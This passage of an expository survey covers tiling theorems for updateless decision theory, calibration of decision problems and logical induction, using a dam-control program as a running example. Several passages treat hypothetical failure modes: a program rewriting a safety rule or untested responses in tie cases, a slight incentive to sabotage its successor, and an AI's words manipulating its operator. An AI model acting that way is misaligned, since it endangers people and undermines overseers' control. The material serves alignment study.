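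This conversion must finish and produce a single table, so the model excludes edits that trigger one another forever and edits whose combined effect depends on the order of conversion. These restrictions introduce a modest notion of time, because an edit can't change something the agent has already done.

### Choosing one response or a whole policy

Wei Dai's original theory, now called UDT 1.0, chooses one table entry at a time. At observation o, it takes the action a with the highest value of

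E[u | at o, I do a],

where u is utility and the expectation comes from the prior. The agent doesn't yet know what it will do, so "I do a" is an open possibility for each a. UDT 1.1, which Dai proposed in 2010, scores whole tables by

E[u | my policy is π],

picks the best one, and looks up the entry for the current observation.

Dai made the change because UDT 1.0 can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose two copies of an agent are in rooms numbered 1 and 2, each with buttons A and B. They win 10 if they press different buttons and nothing otherwise. UDT 1.1 compares the four possible policies, finds two that are worth 10, and picks the one that comes first in its list. Both copies use the same list, so they pick the same policy. If that policy is "A in room 1, B in room 2", the copy in room 1 presses A and the copy in room 2 presses B.

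UDT 1.0 in room 1 must consider what pressing A would indicate about its copy's choice in room 2. If it expects the copy to press the same button, both buttons are worth 0. If it expects the opposite button, both are worth 10. If it sees no connection and thinks A and B are equally likely in room 2, both are worth 5. The buttons tie in all these cases, so an agent that breaks ties alphabetically presses A in both rooms and wins nothing.

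Demski and colleagues give an example without a tie. An agent presses a red or a green button, forgets doing so, hears that this is its second try, and presses again. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for red both times, and nothing for a mixture. If it thinks there is an 80 percent chance that it presses red on the other try, then red is worth 0.8 × 5 = $4 and green is worth 0.2 × 10 = $2. An agent that reasons this way on both tries ends up with $5 instead of $10. If the two tries looked identical to it, it would have only one entry to choose, and UDT 1.0 would pick green.

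A suitable edit would fix either problem. In room 1, an agent that values each button at 5 strictly prefers "press A and force B in room 2", which is worth 10. UDT 1.0 therefore does not endorse itself in such games, and any tiling theorem for it must exclude them.

### The theorem for UDT 1.1, and Demski's objection

Theorem 1 is that UDT 1.1 does not strictly prefer any self-modifying policy. Its only assumption is *Policy Fairness*, which means that two policies with the same effective policy have the same expected utility. Rewards may depend on what the agent does, but not on how it came to do it. For example, a world may fairly penalise an agent for walking east, since it could walk another way, but not for being written in C++ instead of Python. Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable, because if someone could tell real edits from pretended ones and paid a million dollars for real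 ones, any agent that wanted money would edit itself.

The proof starts by converting a policy with edits into its effective policy, which has none. Converting the effective policy again changes nothing, so both policies have the same effective policy. By Policy Fairness, the two are worth the same, so no policy with edits can beat every policy without them.

The main objection to this result is Demski's own. In a grant proposal on Manifund, a website for funding charitable projects, Demski calls it trivial to trust a process whose output you already know. A theorem about such trust could only help people who knew what an AI would do in every situation that might arise. A UDT 1.1 agent is in this position. It works out the whole table at once, so Monday's program has already settled what Tuesday's program will do at every reading, leaving no later decision to trust. That breaks the Vingean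 principle. It is also impractical, because a table with only 20 two-way choices has more than a million versions to compare.

The objection seems decisive against Theorem 1 as an account of trust. It is weaker against the theorem as a consistency check, because causal decision theory fails that check even when the agent can foresee everything it will do.

### A theorem for UDT 1.0 that assumes too much

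UDT 1.0 looks more promising because it chooses each response while unsure about the others. Theorem 2 is that UDT 1.0 does not strictly prefer any self-modifying action, given Policy Fairness and a second assumption, *Policy Coordination*. Under Policy Coordination, if a policy is at least as good overall as the agent's actual one, then each of its responses, scored alone, is at least as good as the agent's actual response. The red and green button game violates this. Pressing green both times is the better policy, worth $10 rather than $5, but when the agent scores a single response, it values green at $2 and red at $4.

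The proof is by contradiction. Suppose UDT 1.0 strictly preferred an edit at some observation. The agent's effective policy replaces that edit with a pretence and, by Policy Fairness, is worth just as much overall. By Policy Coordination, the pretence is then at least as good as the edit at that observation, which contradicts the strict preference.

Demski and colleagues are not satisfied with this either. The agent trusts itself only because of a "bold and unjustifiable assumption" that it believes its decisions are good, not because of anything about how it makes them.

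### The theorem in which the agent reasons about its own rule

Theorem 3 has the same conclusion as Theorem 2 but replaces its assumptions with five others. It is the main result and the only one in the body of the paper that satisfies the Vingean principle.

Let m be an edit available at observation o that forces the action b₀ at another observation o′, and let m̂ be the corresponding pretence. Let V(a) be the prior expected utility of "at o, I do a", and let V(a, b) be the prior expected utility of "at o, I do a, and at o′, I do b". In every maximum below, a ranges over ordinary actions, meaning actions that modify nothing.

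1. V(m) = V(m̂, b₀), by *Fine-Grained Fairness*.
2. V(m̂, b₀) ≤ maxₐ V(a, b₀), because m̂ is one of the ordinary actions.
3. This is at most the value of the best pair, the maximum of V(a, b) over both a and b, because b₀ is one of the possible b.
4. This is at most maxₐ V(a, "whatever the best pair has at o′"), by *Faith in Joint Argmax*.
5. This equals maxₐ V(a, "whatever UDT 1.0 picks at o′"), by *Action Coordination*.
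6. This equals maxₐ V(a), by *Knowledge of Decision Procedure*.

So V(m) ≤ maxₐ V(a), and some ordinary action is at least as good as the edit. The phrases in quotation marks are essential because they describe the later action only as the output of a calculation, so the agent doesn't need to know which action that is.

In counterfactual mugging, o is Sunday, o′ is Omega's request after tails, and b₀ is paying. Every line of the chain then equals $4,950. If an updateful rule replaced UDT 1.0, the chain would fail at line 5, because the agent pays at o′ in the best pair but the updateful rule gives refusal.

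The fifth assumption, *Limited Self-Modification*, lets the proof consider only two observations. Each edit may force exactly one policy point. The forced action may not be another edit, and an edit may not alter the entry for the observation at which the agent makes it. Without this limit, one edit could set off a chain of others, and comparing pairs of observations would miss most of the effects. The restriction is severe. Replacing the dam program's planning routine, for example, would change its response to many readings, so Theorem 3 doesn't cover it. Demski and colleagues expect that later work can relax the limit a good deal, though not completely for agents that learn. An agent can't learn whether a permanent change to itself was good, because it never sees all the consequences.

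### Fairness between editing and deciding

Fine-Grained Fairness, which justifies line 1, makes an edit worth exactly as much as pretending to edit and later taking the action the edit would have forced. It rules out rewards for editing itself and differences in value based on what each choice indicates about other agents.

In *When does EDT seek evidence about correlations?*, Finnveden gives an example in which Alice and Bob each build a successor that can pay $1 to give the other side $10. Alice, who follows evidential decision theory, can build either an updateless agent or a program that never pays. She thinks Bob is equally likely to build either, and that two updateless successors would almost certainly act alike. Her updateless successor would pay, because paying is evidence that an updateless counterpart pays too. It calculates that paying is worth −1 + 0.5 × 10 = $4 and not paying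 is worth about $0.

Alice's choice of what to build, however, gives her no evidence about Bob's side, so she expects Bob's successor to pay half the time whatever she builds. The program that never pays is therefore worth $5 to her and the updateless agent only $4, so she builds the program. Fine-Grained Fairness fails here because forcing her successor not to pay is worth $5, while the successor's own decision not to pay is worth about $0.

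Finnveden raised this objection to UDT in August 2024, in the discussion of Demski's *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*. Demski had written there that UDT's endorsement of itself was "only a conjecture", and Finnveden thought the conjecture was probably false. Demski replied that tiling results always depend on assumptions, and that this one needed a big assumption of the expected kind, namely that a decision and an earlier edit enforcing it have the same correlations with everything else. Fine-Grained Fairness, published in March 2025, has that effect.

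Finnveden agreed that such an assumption would block the counterexample, but doubted that it holds in practice. If a person decides how an AI will act in a thousand years, that decision probably correlates mostly with other people's decisions, whereas if the AI decides, with far more computing power, its choice probably correlates mostly with those of other superintelligent machines. The doubt is more serious for human trust in AI than for an agent that makes a small edit overnight, because the person and the AI are such different decision-makers.

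### Faith in Joint Argmax

An *argmax* is the option at which a score is highest, and the joint argmax is the pair of actions with the highest score. Line 4 compares two suppositions about the agent's later action, at o′. One is that the agent takes a specific action, and the other is only that it takes whichever action belongs to the best pair. Faith in Joint Argmax is the assumption that the second supposition is worth at least as much as the first.

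This can fail if the agent is unsure of its own calculations. Suppose the best pair has the gates open at o′ and scores 7, while the best pair with closed gates scores 6. If the program is only 80 percent sure that its calculation will favour open gates, the abstract description is worth 0.8 × 7 + 0.2 × 6 = 6.8. An edit that forces the gates open is worth 7, which is 0.2 more, so the program prefers the edit. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* (2026) proves that such an error does not grow along the chain. If the assumption falls short by some amount, an edit can beat the best ordinary action by no more than that amount.

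The two-room game violates the assumption for a different reason. Its two best pairs tie at 10. If an agent in room 1 knows that room 2 will press its half of a best pair, but not how room 2 breaks ties, it can't tell whether room 2 will press A or B. With A and B equally likely, each of the agent's own buttons is worth 5, but Faith in Joint Argmax requires one of them to be worth 10.

This assumption requires the agent to value its action as highly as if it foresaw the action, even though it need not foresee it. Demski and colleagues consider the assumption one of the theorem's main weaknesses. They compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is, and call it almost a violation of the Vingean principle.

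The assumption also resembles the condition in Dorst and colleagues' theorem that the predecessor expects the successor's choice to do at least as well as any option the predecessor could pick now. Dorst and colleagues derive that expectation from total trust, a condition on the successor's estimates. Demski and colleagues assume something like the expectation directly, with the agent's own later calculation as the expert. Theorem 3 therefore explains how an agent gets from confidence in maximisation to endorsing itself, but not why it should have that confidence.

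### Coordination and independence

UDT 1.0 scores each response alone and never computes a best pair. Line 5 therefore needs Action Coordination, which assumes the agent is certain that the response scoring best alone at o′ is also the one in the best pair. This assumption fails in the example of the red and green buttons, where red scores best alone but green belongs to the best pair. An edit that presses green now and forces green later is therefore worth $10, while pressing red without an edit is worth $4.

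An appendix to the paper contains an earlier version of the result, Theorem 4, which uses a cruder coordination assumption. Under this assumption, *Naive Action Coordination*, learning which ordinary action the agent takes at one observation never changes the best action at another. The two-room game violates this assumption because learning that the agent pressed A in room 1 makes B the best button in room 2. Theorem 4 has a slightly stronger conclusion, that an edit is never better than its own pretence, but Demski and colleagues prefer Theorem 3 because its coordination assumption is weaker.

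Neither theorem has a separate independence condition, but the 2026 paper uses one to derive Action Coordination. It requires that the agent's choice at one observation carry no information about its choice at the other. The paper gives an example of how the agent can go wrong without it. Action X scores 0.9 if the agent makes response 1 at the other observation and 0.2 if it makes response 2, while action Y scores 0.8 and 0.1. X is better either way. But if doing X is a sure sign of response 2 and doing Y is a sure sign of response 1, the agent expects 0.2 from X and 0.8 from Y. It picks Y, although an edit that did X and forced response 1 would score 0.9. Independence would prevent this, but it is a strong assumption when the same code makes both choices.

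### What the agent must know about itself

Knowledge of Decision Procedure is the assumption that the agent is certain it will follow UDT 1.0 at o′, though it may not know what UDT 1.0 will recommend. Because the agent already believes it will do whatever UDT 1.0 picks, conditioning on this at line 6 changes nothing, and the condition drops out. An agent that lacks this certainty can have a reason to edit itself. If on Monday it sees a 1 percent chance of a fault that would make it choose badly on Tuesday, it may prefer to choose Tuesday's response in advance, especially since edits in this model never fail.

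Demski and colleagues assume a coherent prior, meaning one that obeys the laws of probability. Lines 5 and 6 rely on this to replace one description of the later action with another that the agent is certain is equivalent. An incoherent agent might value the two descriptions differently and want to edit itself for that reason alone. The prior must also give nonzero probability to every action the proof covers, because otherwise the conditional expectations are undefined.

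A prior can be coherent without being sensible. A reader of Nesov's post imagined a second being that pays $10,000 only to agents that would refuse Omega. If an agent meets this being with probability p and Omega with probability 1 − p, a policy of paying Omega is worth $4,950 × (1 − p) and refusing is worth $10,000 × p. UDT therefore pays only if p is below about one third. An agent with an absurdly high p would refuse, and the theorem would apply to it just as well, so self-endorsement is no evidence that an agent's prior is good.

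The 2026 paper describes Theorem 3 as assuming logical omniscience, though *Understanding Trust* doesn't list this among its assumptions. Full omniscience would undermine the proof, because an agent that knew its own rule and all the consequences of its beliefs would know what it was going to do, and every other action would have probability zero. The proof needs an agent that doesn't know which action its calculation will produce but does know how much that action is worth. This requirement comes mainly from Faith in Joint Argmax. The agent also has to form expectations about its own expectations. For this, Demski and colleagues suggest a framework by Christiano and colleagues that is not computationally feasible. Attempts to remove the idealisation start from logical induction instead.

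### What ties allow

Under all four theorems, the agent has no *strict* preference for self-modification. If a self-modification and an ordinary action are equally good, the agent may take either. This result is weaker than Demski's 2024 definition of tiling, under which no self-modification will change the properties in question.

Some ties are harmless, as when a UDT agent edits itself on Sunday so that it will pay Omega on Monday, which it would have done anyway. But others could matter a great deal. If the dam program's prior gives no chance to some gauge reading, its response to that reading doesn't affect its expected utility. It could then rewrite the response to open every gate above a town without losing any expected utility, and the successor would open them if the reading did occur. It could likewise rewrite a safety rule that it follows but that its utilities don't reflect. The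 theorem protects expected utility as measured from the prior, so it protects a particular behaviour only as far as that expected utility depends on it.

Designers could narrow the gap by making the agent break ties in favour of ordinary actions. When the theorem's assumptions hold, the agent loses nothing by this, since some ordinary action is always at least as good as the edit. A small cost for editing can have a similar effect. If opening the code editor cost a dollar, editing before the coin toss would be worth $4,949 and leaving the code alone $4,950.

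### What the theorem is good for

Demski treats results like these as sanity checks. Their assumptions won't hold exactly in the real world, but the results show that a decision theory behaves reasonably in the easier cases where the assumptions do hold. Where the assumptions fail, Demski would still count it as a success if UDT chose its successor reasonably, even if that successor did not follow UDT.

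Theorem 3 also provides a kind of argument that was difficult to make in the proof-based approach. The agent knows its successor's rule but not its actions, and concludes from the rule that it does not need to interfere. The agent does not have to prove that whatever its successor proves is true, so the Löbian obstacle does not arise.

The theorem can also help diagnose an unstable design. If a UDT 1.0 agent strictly prefers an edit that the model allows, at least one of the other assumptions must be false, and the remedy depends on which. An agent that wants to force green on its second try has a coordination problem, which choosing whole policies would solve. An agent that wants to lock in Tuesday's response to guard against a fault needs more reliable hardware, and a different decision theory would not help.

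## Actions that may disrupt the agent, and which decision problems count

The 2025 theorems divide an agent's options into edits, which always succeed, and ordinary actions, which never affect how the agent will choose later. On a real machine, ordinary actions can affect later choices. Installing a new rainfall database on Monday is ordinary maintenance for the dam program, but it could overwrite part of the code that will set the gates on Tuesday. Demski and colleagues had doubts about their own treatment, because the restrictions that kept edits from interfering with one another also required every edit to be certain to work.

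Demski's *Communication & Trust* (2025) drops the special class of edits. Instead, the agent assigns every action some probability of disrupting the agent's computation. Demski wrote the paper for the second ILIAD conference on theoretical alignment and regards the paper as an incremental improvement on the first one.

### An installation with a 5 percent risk

The dam example shows what the change does to an agent's calculations. As before, the program gives a storm a probability of 0.3, and its successor's gauge is wrong one time in ten, so an intact successor is worth 8.2. Suppose the installation has a 5 percent chance of corrupting the successor's routine, and a corrupted routine opens or closes the gates at random. A corrupted successor is worth 0.3 × (0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × 0) + 0.7 × (0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 4) = 5.8. The night after an installation is therefore worth

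0.95 × 8.2 + 0.05 × 5.8 = 8.08.

The risk costs 0.12, so the program should install the database only if the data are worth more than that.

Now suppose every action the program can take on Monday carries this risk, including leaving its code alone. In the older model, it could still write both of Tuesday's gate responses directly into its policy. That edit could not fail, so it would be worth 8.2 and the program would prefer it to every ordinary action. But a real edit writes to the same fallible memory as everything else. If the edit also has a 5 percent chance of leaving the gates to chance, it is worth 8.08 and has no advantage. At 8 percent it is worth about 8.01, and the program does better to leave its code alone. The older model overvalued self-modification because edits were its only perfectly reliable actions.

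The change also affects the assumptions behind the main 2025 theorem. The last step of its proof requires the agent to be certain that it will follow its decision rule later, but after an installation the dam program is only 95 percent sure of this. The calculation gives 8.2 if we assume that Tuesday's program follows the rule and 8.08 without that assumption, so the step no longer holds exactly. The older fairness assumption has a similar problem. It compares each edit with a harmless imitation, and there may be no such imitation if every action might disrupt the agent.

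"No strict preference for self-modification" also needs a new reading, since any action might now modify the agent. A natural replacement is that the agent never counts a chance of disruption in an action's favour. The dam program passes this test, because a random successor is worth less to it than an intact one. It would fail if its successor's choices were worth only 5. Random choices would be worth 0.8 more than that, so a 5 percent chance of switching to them would add 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.04 to the value of the installation, and the program would have a slight reason to sabotage its successor.

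### Informing a successor instead of changing it

A predecessor can influence a later choice by altering its successor or by communicating with it. For example, a note from Monday's program changes what Tuesday's program observes but not its policy.

Suppose Monday's program discovers that the gauge is broken and gives random readings. If it does nothing, its successor will rely on the readings, and the night will be worth 5.8. If it leaves a note, the successor will ignore the gauge and keep the gates closed, which is worth 7. An edit that forces the gates closed is also worth 7, so the note and the edit at first look equally good.

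The note and the edit differ in value if the successor may learn something more. Suppose there is an even chance that a technician repairs the gauge overnight, and the successor will be able to tell whether it works. With the note, the successor will use the gauge if it works and ignore it otherwise, which is worth 0.5 × 8.2 + 0.5 × 7 = 7.6. With the edit, the gates stay closed whatever the technician does, so the night is worth only 7. The note remains better even if writing it carries a 5 percent risk of corrupting the successor's routine, since it is then worth 0.95 × 7.6 + 0.05 × 5.8 = 7.51. A predecessor that trusts its successor's judgement should therefore usually prefer to inform it, even at a small risk of disruption.

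A model without a separate class of edits also suits the case where the successor is a person. Nobody could list in advance which of an AI's sentences would inform its operator and which would confuse or manipulate the operator. The AI could still assign each sentence some probability of interfering with the operator's judgement. If it trusted that judgement, it would treat the possible interference as a reason against saying the sentence.

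### From giving advice to choosing a design

These calculations depend on the agent's own estimate of the risk. If installations actually corrupt the routine half the time, an agent that puts the risk at 5 percent will install too readily, but its decision rule may not be to blame. In *Coherent Care* (2026), an essay written while planning the next tiling theorem, Demski considers more generally when a bad result counts against a decision theory.

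The essay defends UDT against the two standard updateful theories. Let s range over states of the world that the agent's action can't affect. After updating on what it has observed, an agent scores action a as follows:

Evidential decision theory (EDT): Σₛ P(s | a) · U(a, s)

Causal decision theory (CDT): Σₛ P(s) · U(a, s)

EDT treats the action as evidence about the state, and CDT does not. Suppose two copies of an agent can each pay $1 to give the other $3. A CDT agent reasons that its copy's choice is already settled, so it keeps its dollar, and neither copy gains anything. An EDT agent takes its own payment as a sign that its copy will pay too, so both pay and gain $2 each. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) shows that updatelessness makes no difference in games like this, where an agent plays against its twin and neither observes anything before choosing.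 Whether an agent should treat its own choice as evidence is therefore a separate question from whether it should update on observations.

Updating does matter in *Transparent Newcomb*. Omega shows the agent two transparent boxes, a small one that always contains $1,000 and a large one. Omega puts $10,000 in the large box only if it predicts that the agent, on seeing that box full, would leave the small one behind. When they see the large box full, CDT and EDT agents take both boxes, since $11,000 is more than $10,000, while a UDT agent leaves the small box. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) points out that the problem has the same structure as Parfit's hitchhiker, in which a driver rescues a stranded traveller only after predicting that the traveller will pay once they reach town.

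Demski contrasts two ways of judging these answers. On the *advice stance*, a decision theorist is like an adviser to someone who already faces a choice. The case is a *decision-point*, which consists of beliefs, preferences and available actions. Taking everything looks like good advice for an agent that can already see $11,000.

On the *design stance*, the theorist chooses a *decision procedure*, a rule that gives an action for every decision-point, and installs it in an agent before anything happens. A decision problem is a possibly random process that takes a procedure as input and produces a world and a utility. If we install CDT in Transparent Newcomb, Omega foresees that the agent would take both boxes and leaves the large one empty, so the agent gets $1,000. An agent with UDT installed gets $10,000.

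A decision problem in this sense may run the procedure at several decision-points, including hypothetical ones, but may not read its source code. This has much the same effect as the fairness assumptions in the 2025 theorems. *Achilles Heels* describes a "mind police" case in which Omega destroys any agent that it judges to be using a certain decision theory. Demski's definition excludes an Omega that identifies the theory by inspecting code. It allows Omega to question the procedure and punish certain answers, but every procedure that gives those answers is punished equally.

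Some philosophers think the two stances don't conflict because CDT and EDT are about which action is best, while UDT is about which policy is best. Demski attributes a similar position to William MacAskill, who has argued that defecting in a prisoner's dilemma can be the right act even if the right sort of person would cooperate. But evaluating policies instead of actions is not enough to produce UDT's answer. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* explains that an agent that wants to act as it would ideally have committed to act must also stop conditioning on its observations. Suppose Omega's predictions are right only 90 percent of the time. An agent that evaluates whole policies after seeing the large box full still expects $11,000 from a policy of taking both boxes and $10,000 from a policy of leaving the small one. Before seeing the boxes, it would expect 0.1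 × 11,000 + 0.9 × 1,000 = $2,000 from the first policy and 0.9 × 10,000 + 0.1 × 1,000 = $9,100 from the second.

### Observation calibration and the Smoking Lesion

Blaming a procedure for acting badly on false information would be unfair. Demski calls a problem *calibrated* for a procedure if the beliefs the problem supplies match what happens when that procedure runs, and offers two ways to make this definition precise.

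In both, the environment may have features that the agent can't see, and the agent's choice depends only on its current decision-point, including any memories. A problem is *observation-calibrated* for a procedure if, whenever the problem runs the procedure with an observation o, the beliefs the problem supplies equal the true probabilities given o. These are the probabilities that result from installing this particular procedure. The agent's utility estimates must be accurate in the same way. If o never occurs under the procedure, the condition doesn't restrict the beliefs.

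The *Smoking Lesion* fails this test. A genetic lesion tends to cause both smoking and cancer, and smoking itself doesn't cause cancer. Suppose half the population has the lesion, everyone with it gets cancer, and nobody else does. Ninety percent of people with the lesion smoke, as do 10 percent of those without it. Smoking has a utility of 10 and cancer has a utility of −100. CDT recommends smoking, since smoking doesn't affect whether someone has the lesion. EDT is usually said to recommend abstaining, because smokers have a 90 percent chance of having the lesion and abstainers only 10 percent. The expected utility is therefore 10 − 90 = −80 for smoking and −10 for abstaining.

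If everyone follows CDT, everyone smokes, so only half of smokers have the lesion, although each agent is told that 90 percent do. An agent that knows it follows CDT must either reject the statistics or conclude that they don't apply to it. The Smoking Lesion is therefore miscalibrated for CDT. It is equally miscalibrated for an EDT procedure that always abstains, because half of those abstainers would have the lesion, not the stated 10 percent. A procedure makes the same choice whenever it has the same beliefs and preferences, so the lesion can affect its choice only by affecting one of these.

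The lesion might influence smoking by causing a craving, which the agent could notice. If the lesion influences smoking only through the craving, then once the agent has noticed it, the decision to smoke would give no further evidence of cancer. This is the *tickle defence* of EDT, and it leads an EDT agent to smoke as well.

Observation calibration creates a difficulty for EDT. Calibrated beliefs give probability zero to any action the procedure won't take, and EDT can't calculate the expected utility of an action with probability zero. Demski considers having EDT never choose such actions, but then the agent could be forced into any action by being told that all the others were impossible. A better option is to give the agent a "trembling hand", a tiny chance of taking each action by accident. In the Smoking Lesion, accidental smokers would have the lesion as often as everyone else. Smoking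 would score 10 − 50 = −40 and abstaining −50, so with calibrated beliefs EDT would smoke, which removes its usual disagreement with CDT about this case.

Transparent Newcomb is observation-calibrated for both CDT and UDT. An agent that observes a full box correctly believes that the box is full. With a perfect Omega, a CDT agent never sees a full box, so the condition doesn't constrain what it would believe if it saw one.

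One reader of the essay had the opposite intuition and thought the Smoking Lesion left some freedom of choice, since people with the lesion can resist smoking, whereas a perfect Omega makes it contradictory to take both boxes after seeing the large one full. That contradiction disappears when Omega is only 90 percent accurate, because agents of either kind sometimes see a full box and are free to choose what to do. CDT still does much worse on average. Another reader objected that Demski's explanation had UDT leaving the small box even after finding the large one empty. The objection is correct for the version given here, because Omega predicts only what the agent would do on seeing a full box, so a UDT agent that finds it empty loses nothing by taking the small one.

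### Subjective-state calibration

Demski's other condition covers the agents that Omega imagines. Each run of a problem involves one or more calls to the procedure, each with a complete set of beliefs. The problem is *subjective-state-calibrated* if the probabilities in every such set of beliefs match what is true across all the runs where that set occurs, including runs where it occurs only inside a prediction.

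By this standard, the simple version of Transparent Newcomb is miscalibrated for CDT. Omega makes its prediction by running the decision procedure with the belief "the large box is full". CDT takes both boxes, so Omega leaves the large box empty, and the belief is false in every run. UDT leaves the small box, so Omega fills the large one, and the belief is true in every run. The problem is therefore calibrated for UDT if Omega is a perfect predictor.

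Demski repairs the problem by having Omega run the procedure with a weaker belief, "I see what appears to be a full box". The agent must then give an accurate probability to being inside Omega's prediction. If a CDT agent always took both boxes, the belief would occur only inside predictions, so the agent would be sure it was in one. It would then want to leave the small box, because doing so causes Omega to fill the large one. If the agent instead always leaves the small box, the belief occurs twice in each run, once in the prediction and once in reality. Counting the two equally, the agent expects that leaving the small box loses $1,000 half the time and gains at least $9,000 the other half, so it still prefers to leave it. CDT therefore reaches the same answer as UDT while still updating.

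The halves in this calculation depend on counting the two occurrences equally, which is a disputed assumption about how agents should reason when they might be in any of several situations. Subjective-state calibration requires an assumption of this kind, which Demski considers a disadvantage.

The choice between the two conditions affects which decision theory looks better. Observation calibration allows a predictor to imagine an agent that sees things that never happen, and updateless agents have the advantage in such cases. Subjective-state calibration requires the agent to have enough information to act well after updating. Demski prefers observation calibration as the more general of the two. Almost any problem that meets the subjective-state condition can be rewritten to meet the observation condition by treating the agent's changes of belief as ordinary conditioning in a larger space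 of possibilities. The reverse translation seems to require limits on powerful predictors, though Demski is open to the two conditions being equally general.

### The claim that UDT is optimal

Demski concludes that UDT is optimal if we accept observation calibration and score a procedure by its average utility. This follows almost immediately, because UDT chooses the policy with the highest expected utility according to its prior, so if the prior matches the problem's true probabilities, no other policy can score higher. CDT can still do poorly on a calibrated problem. In the twin game with the $3 gifts, each CDT agent correctly believes that its copy won't pay, and both end up with nothing.

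The result does not provide one procedure that is best for every problem, because a decision-point contains only the agent's current beliefs, so the designer must supply the prior. In Nesov's version of counterfactual mugging, where Omega asks for $100 on tails, paying has an expected value of $4,950 if the coin is fair. If the coin lands heads only one time in 200, the expected value is 0.005 × 10,000 − 0.995 × 100 = −$49.50. Once the coin has landed tails, an agent whose current beliefs contain no record of the coin's bias faces the same decision-point in both problems, so no single rule for that decision-point can be right in both.

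CDT and EDT avoid this drawback because their recommendations depend only on the decision-point, although CDT also needs information about causes. Demski describes this as a higher standard that they meet on fewer problems. Supplying a prior is easy for theoretical agents that already have one but much harder for real agents. LessWrong's *Open-Minded Updatelessness* entry notes that UDT works well on problems with high probability in its prior but in some senses does not learn. A more basic difficulty, raised in Demski and Garrabrant's *Embedded Agency* (2019), is that UDT makes sense only if the earlier self could foresee every possible situation. An agent smaller than its world will sometimes have to consider possibilities that its earlier self could not describe.

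### Does the restriction make tiling true by definition?

Excluding decision problems can make a theorem worthless. If UDT's defenders could dismiss every case where it does badly as miscalibrated, its success on the remaining cases would be no achievement. Demski invites this suspicion by usually treating miscalibration as a point in a procedure's favour, reasoning that a procedure shouldn't be faulted for a mistake in a situation that can't arise for it.

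The reply is that calibration does not depend on whether the procedure scores well. We can run a procedure, work out the resulting probabilities and compare them with the beliefs it received, without looking at its score. CDT fails several problems that are calibrated for it. Demski would compare two procedures only on problems calibrated for both, and accepts that in some cases miscalibration counts against the procedure itself.

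The optimality claim is still close to true by definition, since UDT maximises the quantity that the test measures, but a tiling theorem is not. In the game with the red and green buttons, a UDT 1.0 agent that presses red both times correctly believes that its other press is red, so its beliefs are calibrated. Yet it strictly prefers an edit that forces green. Calibration alone therefore can't guarantee tiling for an agent that chooses one response at a time. UDT 1.1 avoids this problem, but the agent in its tiling theorem has nothing to trust.

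David Lewis, one of the founders of causal decision theory, had a different objection to conditions of this kind. He accepted that a fully rational agent with complete self-knowledge would never face a Newcomb problem, but thought decision theory should also guide agents that are only partly rational. Demski sees this as an adviser's concern, since a designer has no reason to build in flaws. This reply is inadequate for tiling, where the predecessor has to consider successors that it did not design perfectly, some of which will be wrong about themselves. Demski concedes that calibration is unrealistic, because agents can be badly mistaken and even correct Bayesian updating doesn't always lead to accurate beliefs, but would replace it only with guarantees about what an agent can learn over time, including about its own behaviour.

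### What the next theorem would need

Demski's remaining argument in *Coherent Care* doesn't depend on which calibration condition is right. An agent in nature is a collection of parts and decisions that serve common purposes, as a shark's skin helps it move through water. Good advice to such an agent should not set its decisions against one another. Under one possible test, an agent fails if a change to its procedure would improve the outcome as judged from some of its decision-points without making it worse as judged from any other. The agent that presses red twice fails, since switching to green both times would be better as judged from both decision-points. An agent that refuses to pay in counterfactual mugging passes, because paying is worse as judged after seeing tails.

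This weaker principle therefore allows for some updateful agents. Demski speculates that an agent might legitimately refuse to pay if it cares only about the world it turns out to be in, but says this idea is not fully worked out.

The essay prepares definitions for a tiling theorem without stating or proving one. Demski wants an eventual theorem to cover agents whose concepts change, so that two decision-points in the same problem may have different lists of possible events. This matters for trust between people and AI systems because they may describe the world in different terms. A fixed prior suits such agents poorly because it can't assign probabilities to events it can't express. Demski suggests storing the prior alongside the agent's current beliefs, so that it can also change between decision-points. According to MATS, Demski has since given priority to modelling trust between updateful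 agents.

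## Tiling without logical omniscience

The dam program will often have to rely on a calculation it has not yet run. Suppose that on Monday evening it has all the weather data it will get, but its flood simulation won't finish until midnight. The data and the code already determine whether the simulated reservoir ends above the marked line. A logically omniscient predecessor would know the result, and so would know what its successor will do with the gates. The real program knows neither, and its only reason to leave the choice to its successor is that the successor will have computed for longer.

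The main theorem about total trust treats uncertainty as a list of possible worlds. Under logical uncertainty, only one answer is possible, but the program can't yet tell which. "Logical Induction" gives a way to assign probabilities in such cases and proves that a logical inductor comes to trust its own later probabilities.

### The self-trust theorem

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant et al., 2016) describes an inductor as a market. Each sentence φ is a share that pays $1 if φ is true, and its price on day n, Pₙ(φ), is the probability the inductor assigns to φ. A slow process proves theorems one at a time while efficient trading programs bet on the results. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, gives the example of a sentence stating that another agent will cooperate. The price of that sentence gives an agent with limited computing power a degree of confidence to act on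 while the search for a proof continues.

A logical inductor can assign sensible probabilities to statements long before proofs are available. Garrabrant and colleagues consider digits of π that are too far out to compute in time. If no efficient method predicts these digits, the inductor learns to assign a probability of about 10 percent to each one being a 7.

The self-trust theorem concerns a sequence of sentences φ₁, φ₂, … that a program can list efficiently. For each day n, choose a later day m and a threshold pₙ. Day m can be as late as 2ⁿ, as long as the inductor can work out which day it is by the time it arrives. Then

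Eₙ[1(φₙ) · Ind(Pₘ(φₙ) > pₙ)] ≳ₙ pₙ · Eₙ[Ind(Pₘ(φₙ) > pₙ)].

Eₙ is the inductor's expectation on day n. 1(φₙ) equals 1 if the sentence φₙ is true and 0 if it is false. Ind is roughly 1 if the later probability exceeds the threshold and 0 if it doesn't. ≳ₙ means that any shortfall on the left side shrinks to zero as n grows. The formula says that, in the limit, the inductor's present probability for a sentence, given that its later probability will exceed p, is at least about p.

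A betting argument shows why. Let φ be "the simulation ends above the line", with a threshold of 0.8. Suppose the inductor gives a probability of 0.25 to its later price for φ exceeding 0.8, but only 0.15 to the later price exceeding 0.8 and φ being true. The theorem requires the second probability to be at least 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.20. A trader can buy a share in the combined claim for 15 cents and sell 0.8 of a share in the claim about the later price for 20 cents, gaining 5 cents. If the later price does exceed 80 cents, the trader sells φ at that price and pays the 80 cents it owes. If it doesn't, the trader owes nothing. If such mistakes continued forever, the trader could win without limit, which no efficient trader can do against a logical inductor.

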